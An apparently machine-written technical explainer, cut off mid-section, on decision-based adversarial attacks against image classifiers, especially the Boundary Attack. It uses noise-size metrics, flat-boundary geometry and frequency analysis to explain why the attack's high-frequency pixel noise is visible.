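# Pixel-wise decision-based attacks and the visible high-frequency noise they leave in images

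## What a decision-based attack is, and how the size of image noise is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "tiger cat" or "bus". An adversarial attack alters a picture so that the classifier's label changes while the picture, ideally, looks the same to a person. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, a neural network for recognising objects, which may correctly label a photograph as a tiger cat but label it as a bus after slight changes to the pixel values.

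In a decision-based attack (or hard-label attack), the attacker submits a picture to a classifier and sees only the label it returns. Each submission is called a query. The best-known attacks of this kind add random noise to the pixels and then use thousands of queries to shrink it. If the attacker stops early, the picture fools the classifier but has visible grain all over it.

Researchers commonly attribute the noise's visibility to its high frequency, meaning that it varies sharply from one pixel to the next. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, refers to "unnatural, high-frequency visual artifacts". But visibility may also depend on the noise's size, since a faint high-frequency pattern may be invisible where a strong one is obvious. Distinguishing the two explanations requires some geometry and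 agreed ways of measuring size.

### Pictures as points

Many classifiers take colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture is a list of 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Papers on attacks usually divide by 255, so that the values run from 0 to 1.

If we treat these numbers as coordinates, a picture is a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. An all-black picture is at one corner and an all-white one is at the opposite corner, √150,528, or about 388, away. The classifier gives every point a label and so divides the space into regions. The surface where the label changes is the decision boundary.

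A perturbation is the attacked picture minus the original, which makes it an arrow from one point to another. The attack works if the tip of the arrow lies across the boundary, and the attacker wants the shortest arrow that gets there. With $x$ for the original picture, $\delta$ for the perturbation, $C$ for the classifier and $y$ for the correct label, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq y.$$

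This is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label $t$, and the condition becomes $C(x+\delta) = t$. That is usually much harder, because $x+\delta$ has to land in the region for $t$ rather than anywhere outside the region for the correct label. Khine and colleagues tested both versions of the HopSkipJump attack on ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. After 10,000 queries, the average length of the perturbation was 4.7 for untargeted attacks and 21.6 for targeted ones.

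### What the attacker sees

Brendel and colleagues sorted attacks by the information they require.

In a gradient-based attack (often called "white-box"), the attacker has the network itself and can compute, for every pixel value at once, whether raising it would push the classifier towards or away from a mistake. This is very efficient. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) reports that an attack can take as few as 10 gradient computations for a ResNet classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

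In a score-based (or soft-label) attack, the attacker can't see inside the network but can see the confidence score it assigns to each label. The attacker can estimate the gradient numerically by repeatedly making small changes to the image and measuring how the correct label's score changes.

A transfer-based attack makes the altered image without using the target classifier. The attacker trains a substitute network on similar data, uses gradients to alter an image so that the substitute misclassifies it, and hopes that the same image also fools the target. Sometimes it doesn't, and the attacker also needs to know something about the target's training data.

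*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) defines a decision-based attack as one in which the attacker observes only the output labels. Brendel and colleagues gave three reasons for taking such attacks seriously. First, deployed systems rarely reveal their scores. Second, a decision-based attack needs neither training data nor a substitute network, so it is simpler to apply than a transfer-based one. Third, defenders can mask a gradient, or spoil numerical estimates of it by adding randomness to the network, but a classifier must return its decision to be useful.

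Decision-based attacks need many queries. Guo and colleagues put the number needed to attack ResNet without gradients at 10,000 to 100,000. A model's score shifts slightly with almost every small change to the image, but its label changes only when the image crosses the decision boundary, so a query made far from the boundary gives the attacker no information about which direction to move. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that the search therefore has to stay in a narrow zone around the boundary.

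Most such attacks therefore have the two stages that *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes as typical. First, the attacker finds a point on the boundary. The starting point can be any picture with a suitable wrong label, however little it resembles the original. An untargeted attack can start from random noise, and a targeted one from a photograph of the target class. The attacker then repeatedly halves the straight line between this picture and the original, keeping the half in which the label changes. Ten queries locate the crossing to within a thousandth of the line's length. In the second stage, the attacker looks for boundary points closer to the original. The attacks differ mainly in how they do this. The Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel and colleagues, uses a random walk.

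So the attacker usually has a misclassified picture almost from the start and uses the remaining queries to make the perturbation smaller. Researchers therefore have to choose how small the perturbation must be for the attack to count as a success. Guo and colleagues counted an untargeted attack as successful once the mean squared error, a measure of size explained below, dropped under 0.001.

### Two meanings of "pixel-wise"

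Khine and colleagues use "pixel-wise" for any attack that searches directly over raw pixel values rather than over, for example, the compressed code inside an image generator. HopSkipJump is pixel-wise in this sense, even though a typical step changes all 150,528 values together. Other authors use the term only for attacks that change one pixel at a time and may leave nearly the whole picture untouched.

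The two produce quite different noise, an even grain in one case and isolated specks in the other, so a claim about "pixel-wise noise" can be true of one and false of the other. The wider meaning is the more useful one for questions about visible noise, since it takes in the Boundary Attack and most of its successors. (Guo and colleagues apply the word to the perturbation instead of the search, for small changes scattered across an image.)

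### Norms and grey levels

A norm turns the 150,528 entries of a perturbation into one number. Three are common:

- The L2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the ordinary length of the arrow.
- The maximum norm, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single value.
- The L0 "norm" counts the pixels (or the separate colour values) that change at all. It isn't strictly a norm, since doubling a perturbation doesn't double the count.

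Two changes to a picture can be the same size by one of these measures and very different sizes by the others. Turning only one black pixel white gives an L2 norm of √3, about 1.73. Changing every value in the picture by 1.14 grey levels, up or down, gives the same L2 norm. But the maximum norm is 255 grey levels in the first case and 1.14 in the second, and the number of changed pixels is 1 in the first and 50,176 in the second.

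An L2 norm of 1.73 means little to most readers, and a change in grey levels is easier to picture. The steps are short. The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of values, $n$. Its square root is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a typical change per value, and multiplying by 255 puts that in grey levels:

$$\text{RMSE in grey levels} = 255 \cdot \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx 0.66 \cdot \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{for } n = 150{,}528.$$

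For a 224×224 image, the grey-level figure is about two thirds of the L2 norm. Engineers often quote the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) instead. For pixel values from 0 to 1, it equals $10\log_{10}(1/\text{MSE})$ decibels, so less noise gives a higher number.

| L2 norm | MSE (0-to-1 scale) | RMSE in grey levels | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.000019 | 1.1 | 47 dB |
| 5 | 0.00017 | 3.3 | 38 dB |
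| 12.27 | 0.001 | 8.1 | 30 dB |
| 30 | 0.006 | 20 | 22 dB |
| 60 | 0.024 | 39 | 16 dB |

The 12.27 row shows the threshold that Guo and colleagues used. They treat it as a sign that the noise is hard to see, but they report no test with viewers to support this, and a change of eight grey levels in every value may be visible. Turning 50 black pixels white would produce the same total error.

The factor of two thirds holds only for this picture size. On the 32 × 32 pictures of CIFAR-10, a common test set, an L2 norm of 1.7 corresponds to nearly 8 grey levels instead of 1. Papers on image quality often compute the MSE on the 0-to-255 scale, which multiplies it by 65,025, so an MSE of 0.001 becomes 65.

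### Measures that try to match the eye

MSE measures how much a picture has changed, but not the type of change. *Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) showed this with a photograph of a boat, distorted in several ways that each gave an MSE of 210 (about 14 grey levels). Brightening the whole picture slightly did little harm, while blur and heavy JPEG compression degraded it badly.

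Their alternative, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the two pictures one small window at a time. Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, set out the usual form, which combines into

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_1\mu_2 + C_1)(2\sigma_{12} + C_2)}{(\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + C_1)(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + C_2)}.$$

$\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the mean brightnesses of the two pictures within the window, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are their variances, and $\sigma_{12}$ is their covariance, which is high when both get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants prevent division by almost zero. On the 0-to-255 scale they are usually $C_1 = (0.01 \times 255)^2 \approx 6.5$ and $C_2 = (0.03 \times 255)^2 \approx 58.5$. The standard window is 11 pixels wide and gives most weight to its centre. The picture's score is the average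 over all window positions, and it equals 1 only if the two pictures are identical. The brightened boat picture scored 0.99 and the blurred one 0.71.

It's worth putting random noise through the formula. Suppose the noise has variance $s^2$ and no relation to the picture. On average it leaves the mean and the covariance alone and adds $s^2$ to the variance of the attacked picture, so the score for a window is roughly

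$$\frac{2\sigma_1^2 + C_2}{2\sigma_1^2 + s^2 + C_2}.$$

Noise of 8 grey levels, for which $s^2$ is about 65, gives a score of about 0.47 in a patch of blank sky, where $\sigma_1 = 0$, and 0.98 in a patch of foliage with $\sigma_1 = 40$. The L2 norm would count the noise equally in both patches. Wang and colleagues intended the score to depend on texture in this way, because busy texture hides small errors from the eye. With noise of 1.1 grey levels, even the blank sky scores 0.98.

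Venkataramanan and colleagues found that software packages use different windows to compute SSIM, and that some shrink the picture first. A small gap between SSIM values from two papers may therefore come from the software.

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, starts from a neural network instead of a formula about brightness. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, pass both pictures through an image-recognition network and record the activations at several layers. At each position in a layer these activations form a vector, which they scale to unit length. LPIPS is then a weighted squared distance between the two sets of vectors:

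$$d(x, x') = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot (\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}'^{\,l}_{hw}) \right\|_2^2,$$

where $l$ runs over the layers, $h$ and $w$ over the $H_l \times W_l$ positions in a layer, and $w_l$ holds one weight per channel. Identical pictures score 0.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the LPIPS weights to human judgments. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, showed them a 64 × 64 patch with two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. Even before fitting, distances from three standard networks agreed with human choices 67 to 69% of the time, compared with 63% for both L2 distance and SSIM and 50% for guessing. People agreed with one another only 74% of the time, so LPIPS has a real lead, but there was little room for a higher score. The distortions included blur, compression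 and several kinds of random noise, but no noise from an attack on a classifier.

Khine and colleagues report L2, SSIM and LPIPS for the same attacks, which helps show how the three scales compare. In untargeted attacks on a Vision Transformer, a more recent type of classifier, HopSkipJump left an average L2 norm of 28.6 (19 grey levels), an SSIM of 0.56 and an LPIPS of 0.38 after 1,000 queries. CGBA, a later decision-based attack, reached an average L2 norm of 1.7 (1.1 grey levels), an SSIM of 0.993 and an LPIPS of 0.019 after 10,000 queries.

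## The Boundary Attack: a random walk that changes every pixel independently

The Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel and colleagues, starts from a misclassified picture and moves it towards the original in small random steps, discarding any step that brings back the correct label. Most earlier attacks start from the original and disturb it until the label changes. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of attacks that need no access to the network's internals, classes the Boundary Attack as a random search. The attacker never estimates the boundary's orientation and learns about the boundary only from the steps that fail.

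The method had a precursor in digital watermarking, the practice of hiding an invisible mark in a picture. According to *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020), since 1997 watermarking researchers had studied attackers who can only query a sealed detector, and a late attack from that literature also used random directions.

### The starting picture

For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel value of the starting image uniformly at random between 0 and 255, so the image looks like television static. If the classifier gives it the same label as the original image, the attacker draws another.

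This starting point is far from the original image. A uniform random value differs from a mid-grey pixel by 74 grey levels (root-mean-square) and from a black or white one by 147. For a 224 × 224 colour picture with pixel values scaled to 0–1, the first perturbation has an L2 norm between 112 and 224. When Chen and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack, they started closer to the original, using the default method in the software library Foolbox. They blended the original with uniform noise and raised the noise's weight until the label changed.

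One of Brendel and colleagues' targeted examples starts with a photograph of a Dalmatian and ends with an image that looks like a tiger cat but that the classifier still labels as a Dalmatian.

### One step of the walk

Let $x$ be the original, $z$ the current misclassified picture and $d = \|z - x\|$ the distance between them. Two numbers control the step: $\alpha$, the length of the sideways move, and $\beta$, the length of the inward move, both as fractions of $d$. (Brendel and colleagues write δ and ε.) The attacker then does the following:

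1. Draw a separate Gaussian random number for each of the 150,528 values, and scale the whole set to length $\alpha d$. Call it $\eta$.
2. Add $\eta$ to $z$ and project the result onto the sphere of radius $d$ around the original, which gives $z' = x + d\,\frac{z + \eta - x}{\|z + \eta - x\|}$. The picture has moved sideways but is no nearer to the original.
3. Query $z'$. If the label is correct again, throw the step away and return to the first step.
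4. Move inward: $z'' = x + (1-\beta)(z' - x)$.
5. Query $z''$. If the classifier still gets it wrong, $z''$ becomes the new current picture. Otherwise the attacker stays at $z$.

Throughout, the attacker clips any value that falls outside the range from 0 to 255.

The projection changes the random draw very little, because in 150,528 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√150,528, or 1/388. The sideways move is therefore nearly pure Gaussian noise, which changes each colour value of each pixel independently. Such noise has equal expected power at all frequencies, though later versions of the attack draw smoother noise. Each move is also faint. At a distance of 30, where the perturbation measures about 20 grey levels, a sideways move with $\alpha = 0.01$ changes a typical value by 0.2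 grey levels.

Brendel and colleagues adjust both step lengths during the walk. If the sideways move is short enough that the boundary is roughly flat at that scale, about half of these moves should stay on the misclassified side. The attacker shortens $\alpha$ when the share falls well below half and lengthens it when the share is near half or higher. The attacker adjusts $\beta$ in the same way, using the success rate of the inward move. The walk ends when $\beta$ has shrunk to nearly zero.

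*Guessing Smart* (2018), which proposes a modified version of the attack, gives 0.01 as the suggested setting for both lengths in the original, but uses 0.05 sideways and 0.002 inward. A flat-boundary calculation below gives a reason to prefer a short inward move.

### Needed and leftover noise

Suppose the boundary near the original is flat, at distance $D$. Then the shortest perturbation that changes the label is perpendicular to the boundary and has length $D$. Maho and colleagues base their own attack on this geometry, in which the best possible attacked image is the original's projection onto the boundary.

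The Boundary Attack reaches the boundary somewhere else, at a larger distance $R$ from the original. Its perturbation splits into two parts at right angles:

$$\delta = D\,u + \ell, \qquad \|\ell\| = \sqrt{R^2 - D^2},$$

where $u$ is the unit vector pointing straight at the boundary. The first part is needed, since without it the label would not change. The second part, $\ell$, runs parallel to the boundary. It does nothing for the attack, and the attacker could delete it without losing the wrong label.

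Take $D = 2$ and $R = 12.27$, the size at which Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful. The leftover part has length √(150.6 − 4) ≈ 12.1. In terms of energy, meaning squared length, it makes up about 97% of the perturbation. The needed part alone would be a change of 1.3 grey levels, while the leftover is one of 8. The share falls slowly as the attacker gets closer:

| Distance $R$ | Size in grey levels | Length of leftover | Leftover share of energy |
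|---|---|---|---|
| 36.9 | 24 | 36.8 | 99.7% |
| 12.27 | 8.1 | 12.1 | 97% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 84% |
| 2.83 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 50% |

On this account, almost all of the grain a viewer sees in a half-finished attack is waste. If anything, $D = 2$ understates the leftover share. On ResNet-50, Brendel and colleagues' converged perturbations had a median L2 norm of about 0.12. Using that value for $D$ would raise the leftover share at 12.27 to 99.99%.

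This analysis assumes a flat boundary, but real boundaries curve. *GeoDA* (2020), another attack built on near-flat boundaries, notes that deep networks have a small but non-zero curvature, so even a perfect measurement of the boundary's direction at one point doesn't give the exact direction of the shortest perturbation. The boundary also can't stay flat far from the original image. If it did, then at $D = 2$ random noise would typically need an L2 norm of nearly 800 to cross it, twice the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one, yet images of random pixels do get wrong labels. The split is therefore a reasonable guide near the original but a rough one at the distances where the walk begins.

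### What the leftover looks like

Early in the walk, much of the remaining perturbation may be a shrunken copy of the starting perturbation rather than the sum of the Gaussian noise the attacker has added. Each inward move scales down the whole perturbation, including whatever remains of the start, and the sideways moves replace the old direction only gradually. After $k$ accepted moves of relative length $\alpha$, the fraction of the perturbation that still points in its original direction is about $e^{-k\alpha^2/2}$. With $\alpha$ held at 0.01, that is 95% after 1,000 accepted moves and 37% after 20,000. Longer moves would reduce this fraction faster, since the exponent grows with the square of $\alpha$.

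In an untargeted attack, the starting perturbation is random pixels minus the original. It adds white noise and a faint negative of the original, which lowers the picture's contrast. If a picture's values spread by about 64 grey levels around mid-grey, a perturbation of size 12.27 that still points in its starting direction would add noise of about 6 grey levels and reduce contrast by 8%.

In a targeted attack, the most visible part of the perturbation is at first what remains of the starting photograph, including its edges and large shapes, rather than random noise. In the Dalmatian example, Brendel and colleagues report that after around 10,000 queries a person sees a cat and no trace of the dog.

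The leftover randomness seems to disappear by the end of the walk. Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on one picture, and the runs converged on basically two different perturbations of similar size. If leftover randomness had still dominated, each run would have produced a different perturbation.

### Why the walk takes so long

The same flat-boundary model gives an estimate of the speed. Suppose that the current picture lies exactly on the boundary. A sideways move has length $\alpha R$, but because it points in a random direction, it carries the picture across the boundary or back by only about $\alpha\|\ell\|/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of values. The inward move then pulls the picture back towards the correct side by $\beta D$. To keep the wrong label, the gain has to cover the loss, so $\beta$ can't be much larger than

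$$\beta \approx \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{\|\ell\|}{D}.$$

In the worked example, $\|\ell\|/D$ is about 6 and $\sqrt{n}$ is 388, so the inward move is about 1.6% as long as the sideways one. With $\alpha = 0.01$, each successful step would shorten the perturbation by 0.016%, and halving it at that rate would take more than 4,000 successful steps. When the leftover has shrunk to the length of the needed part, the inward move is only about 0.25% as long as the sideways one.

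The formula also shows why progress slows. The attacker advances only by removing leftover noise, so each random move achieves less as that noise shrinks. In practice, Brendel and colleagues found that the inward move had to get smaller as the picture got closer to the original. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, a high-quality result takes hundreds of thousands of updates.

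### The results of 2017

Brendel and colleagues compared the finished attack with two attacks that use the network's gradients. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary, repeating until the label changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses a standard optimiser to make the perturbation small and the label wrong at the same time. They scored each attack by its median MSE over 250 ImageNet photographs, where lower is better. The figures below are in units of 10⁻⁷.

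| Untargeted attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

Using only labels, the Boundary Attack came close to DeepFool and beat Carlini–Wagner on all three networks, though Carlini–Wagner ran on its default settings and might have done better with tuning. Carlini–Wagner did better in a targeted test on VGG-19, with 57 against 99 for the Boundary Attack.

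The Boundary Attack also worked against defensive distillation, a training method that blocks simple gradient-based attacks by making a network's gradients vanish. On CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the gradient, failed against the distilled network. The Boundary Attack succeeded with a perturbation about 1.5 times as large as on the ordinary network.

The Boundary Attack needs many queries. Averaged over 20 pictures on ResNet-50, it needed 1.2 million predictions, compared with about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations for DeepFool and 16,000 of each for Carlini–Wagner.

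Converting these scores into grey levels requires knowing their scale, which Brendel and colleagues don't state. Their algorithm works on values from 0 to 255, but the scores must refer to values from 0 to 1. Their plot of distance against queries has an axis that runs from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻⁷. A start from uniform noise has an MSE of at least 0.083 on the 0-to-1 scale, which fits the top of that axis, but at least 5,400 on the 0-to-255 scale. Results on CIFAR-10 also support the 0-to-1 scale. Chen and colleagues report an average L2 norm of 0.33 on that scale for the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, which gives an MSE of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, close to the 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ that Brendel and colleagues report for the same attack.

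The converged ResNet-50 score of 10⁻⁷ therefore means a typical change of 0.08 grey levels. Nobody could see that, whatever its frequency.

### How much noise is left when the attacker stops

Few attackers could submit a million queries. Two later papers tested the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50 with smaller query budgets. Chen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet photographs, and *GeoDA* used 350. The table gives the median L2 norm, with grey levels in brackets.

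| Test | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, Chen and colleagues | 36.9 (24) | 32.0 (21) | 2.7 (1.8) |
| Untargeted, *GeoDA* | 47.9 (31) | 24.7 (16) | 5.1 (3.4) |
| Targeted, Chen and colleagues | 87.5 (58) | 82.9 (54) | 40.9 (27) |

The attack and the way it draws its noise are the same across each row, and only the number of queries differs. After 1,000 queries, the image is covered in heavy grain, but after 20,000 the changes may be two or three grey levels. In targeted attacks, the perturbation is still 27 grey levels after 20,000 queries.

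The exact numbers are less certain than the trend. Guo and colleagues also attacked ResNet-50, and their median image got below 12.27 after 4,020 queries, which is hard to reconcile with medians of 25 and 32 at 5,000 queries. Differences in settings are the most likely cause. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) say in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* that such settings matter a lot for decision-based attacks in general. They tried about five settings per attack and reported the best.

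Brendel and colleagues saw visible noise themselves when they attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognised over 500 brands and one that recognised over 10,000 celebrities. They cropped photographs to a square, shrank them to 100 × 100 pixels and gave the attack only the top name that Clarifai returned. For a few pictures, such as ones with the Shell and SAP logos, the perturbation fell to the order of 10⁻⁷. For most it stayed between 10⁻² and 10⁻³, which is 25 to 8 grey levels, and they describe the noise in some of these as slightly noticeable. They also call most of the pictures close to indistinguishable from the originals, which is hard to believe at 25 grey levels, though plausible at 8 in a busy photograph.

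### Rounding to whole grey levels

A change of 0.08 grey levels also cannot be stored in an image file, which holds only whole grey levels. If every change is smaller than half a level, rounding restores the original image and removes the attack. Half a level is six times the typical change in a converged ResNet-50 attack. If the changes were spread like Gaussian noise, practically none of the 150,528 values would still differ from the original after rounding. A real converged perturbation may be more concentrated, with a few larger changes that survive. A file could have an MSE as low as 10⁻⁷ only if about 980 values changed by one level each and the rest were unchanged.

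Does that matter? Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, argue that it does, since an attacker usually wants to publish a picture, for instance on the web, and publishing means storing it in bytes. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, tested the effect on 20 attack tools, the Boundary Attack among them. They generated attacked pictures from 100 ImageNet photographs, converted the results to whole numbers and asked the classifier again. On VGG-19, the Boundary Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 28% after 5,000 iterations and from 100% to 51% after 1,000. (An iteration isn't a query: in the tests in *GeoDA*, one took 25 queries.)

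The longer run did worse because it had made the perturbation smaller. Its MSE was 1.91 × 10⁻⁵, against 3.56 × 10⁻⁴ for the shorter run. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the size of these figures suggests, those are root-mean-square changes of 1.1 and 4.8 grey levels. Rounding does damage even at these sizes because the attacked picture lies right next to the boundary. If rounding errors acted like fresh random noise and the boundary were flat, they would push the picture back to the correct side about half the time, which fits the 51%. The longer run's 28% is lower, probably because rounding is not random where changes are small. It sets every change under half a grey level to zero, which returns those values to the original.

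Bu and colleagues also turned off the automatic tuning and fixed the step size at one grey level. Success after rounding rose to 62%, but the MSE rose to 0.016, a root-mean-square change of about 32 grey levels.

Attackers with access to gradients have better remedies. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, rounds each pixel value to the nearest whole number and, if the attack then fails, changes one value at a time until it works again. This repair never failed in the paper's tests. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to choose whether to round each value up or down. An attacker who sees only labels can use neither method, because the one-value-at-a-time search also relies heavily on gradients, as Bu and colleagues point out.

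Such an attacker can round every picture before submitting it, so that each label refers to a picture that a file can hold. The final picture can then be saved unchanged, but rounding makes the steps of the walk less accurate. At a distance of 12.27, a sideways move with $\alpha = 0.01$ changes a typical value by 0.08 grey levels. If the attacker keeps an unrounded copy and rounds only for the query, about 6% of the values change by a whole level and the rest stay the same. The submitted picture therefore moves about three times as far as intended, and partly in a different direction.

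Sitawarin and colleagues studied this kind of interference more generally. A deployed system often resizes, crops, compresses or rounds a picture before classifying it, and if these steps remove the attacker's change, the query is wasted. They found that just one of these steps can make decision-based attacks up to seven times less effective if the attacker ignores it. They include rounding but give no separate figure for 8 bits, so Bu and colleagues' test is more direct evidence on the Boundary Attack.

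## Why independent pixel noise can be seen: the noise, the image and the eye

Noise of 8 grey levels can be obvious in one part of a photograph and invisible in another, even though the attacker drew it in the same way everywhere. Its visibility depends on how the noise divides between coarse and fine patterns, what the photograph already contains at each scale, and how well the eye sees detail at that scale.

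### Spatial frequency and the cosine transform

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats over a given distance. Stripes that go from light to dark and back ten times across a picture have a frequency of 10 cycles per image. One cycle needs at least two pixels, a light one and a dark one, so a row of 224 pixels can't hold more than 112 cycles.

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a picture as a sum of waves of different frequencies. For a row of $N$ pixel values $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, give it as

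$$g_k = \lambda_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_0 = \sqrt{1/N}, \quad \lambda_k = \sqrt{2/N} \ \text{ for } k > 0.$$

The coefficient $g_k$ measures how much of wave $k$ the row contains. Wave 0 is flat, and wave $k$ completes $k/2$ cycles across the row. For a whole picture, one applies the formula along every row and then down every column. This gives a grid of 224 × 224 coefficients per colour channel, with the coarsest wave in one corner and the finest in the opposite corner. The inverse transform recovers the picture exactly, and the squared coefficients add up to the same total as the squared pixel values.

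JPEG compression cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and transforms each block separately, so there are only 64 frequencies (Liao, Yeh and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*).

### Independent noise is equally strong at every frequency

Write the transform of a perturbation $\delta$ as $g = W\delta$, where each row of the matrix $W$ holds one wave and has length 1. Suppose the entries of $\delta$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Then the expected power in wave $k$ is

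$$\mathbb{E}[g_k^2] = \sum_n \sum_m W_{kn} W_{km}\, \mathbb{E}[\delta_n \delta_m] = s^2 \sum_n W_{kn}^2 = s^2.$$

Only the terms with $n = m$ remain in the double sum, because $\mathbb{E}[\delta_n\delta_m]$ is zero for any two different pixels. The result doesn't depend on $k$, so every wave has the same expected power. The same argument works in two dimensions. It requires only independence and equal variance, so the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian.

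White noise has the same energy, on average, in every wave. The coarsest eighth along each axis contains 28 × 28 = 784 of the 50,176 waves, so it holds 1/64 of the energy, or 1.6%. Three quarters of the energy is in waves from the finer half of at least one axis. White noise is therefore mostly fine grain, but only because most of the waves are fine.

The amplitude of noise is proportional to the square root of its energy. In independent pixel noise, the lowest eighth of the frequency range in each direction holds 1/64 of the energy, so if the noise has a total amplitude of 8 grey levels, this coarse part has an amplitude of 1. Someone who blurs the picture heavily or looks at it from across a room therefore sees little of the noise.

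The derivation applies to the random part of the Boundary Attack's perturbation. Each sideways move is nearly white, a sum of independent white draws is white, and shrinking the sum doesn't change the shape of its spectrum. The derivation doesn't apply to what remains of the starting photograph in a targeted attack. It is also less accurate in very dark and very bright areas, where about half the random changes would push a value out of range and are clipped.

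The draws are independent across colour channels too, so the grain consists partly of coloured specks. A pixel's brightness is roughly 30% red, 59% green and 11% blue. Independent changes to the three channels partly cancel, so noise of 8 grey levels in each makes the brightness vary by about 5.4 grey levels.

### Photographs are much stronger at coarse scales

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared the average spectrum of the CIFAR-10 pictures with those of 15 kinds of image damage. The pictures concentrate their power at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise spreads its power evenly across all frequencies. They therefore use "high-frequency" as a relative term for noise that has a larger share of fine detail than photographs have.

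As a rule of thumb, the power of a natural image falls as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the frequency. Between 4 and 64 cycles per image, the frequency rises 16-fold and the image's power falls 256-fold, while the noise's power stays level.

The rule also lets us roughly compare the strength of a photograph with that of the noise. For a photograph that follows the rule exactly and whose values spread by 64 grey levels, the table gives the photograph's power in a single wave divided by the noise's power in the same wave.

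| Frequency (cycles per image) | Noise of 8 grey levels | Noise of 24 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,600 | 510 |
| 16 | 290 | 32 |
| 64 | 18 | 2 |
| 112 | 5.8 | 0.65 |

At 24 grey levels, about what the Boundary Attack leaves after 1,000 queries, the noise is stronger than the photograph at frequencies above roughly 90 cycles per image. At 8 grey levels, it is weaker than the photograph's average spectrum at every frequency. It may still be visible in smooth areas such as a clear sky, which has almost no fine detail, because most of a photograph's fine detail is in edges, hair, leaves and fabric.

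### Masking

Texture in an image hides noise, an effect called masking. In a patch of grass whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 40 grey levels, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 8 raises the total to √(40² + 8²) ≈ 40.8, an increase of 2%. In a patch of even sky, the same noise raises it from nearly zero to about 8, so the noise is much easier to see there. The noise also lowers SSIM more in the sky than in the grass.

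Masking depends on the scale of an image's detail as well as its contrast. According to *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023), the visual system detects repeating patterns with parallel filters, each tuned to a band of frequencies. A texture can hide noise in its own band, because the filter for that band is already responding strongly, but it hides noise in other bands much less well. A face in soft light has plenty of contrast, but nearly all of it is in coarse shading. Smooth skin therefore shows pixel noise almost as plainly as sky does, while grass hides it better because its detail is as fine as the noise.

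Subramanian and colleagues measured the opposite kind of masking, in which noise hides objects. They showed 14 people grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs with added noise and asked them to pick one of 16 categories for each. The noise occupied one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide (a doubling of frequency). People lost the ability to recognise objects mainly when the noise fell in a single octave, around 28 to 56 cycles per image. The 76 neural networks they tested were sensitive to noise over a range 2.3 to 6 octaves wide.

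White noise puts only about 15% of its energy into that octave and about 80% above it, which helps explain why a person can still recognise a heavily speckled picture at a glance. The test measured whether people could name the object, not whether they noticed the noise, so it doesn't show that the speckle is invisible.

### Finer patterns are harder to see, past a point

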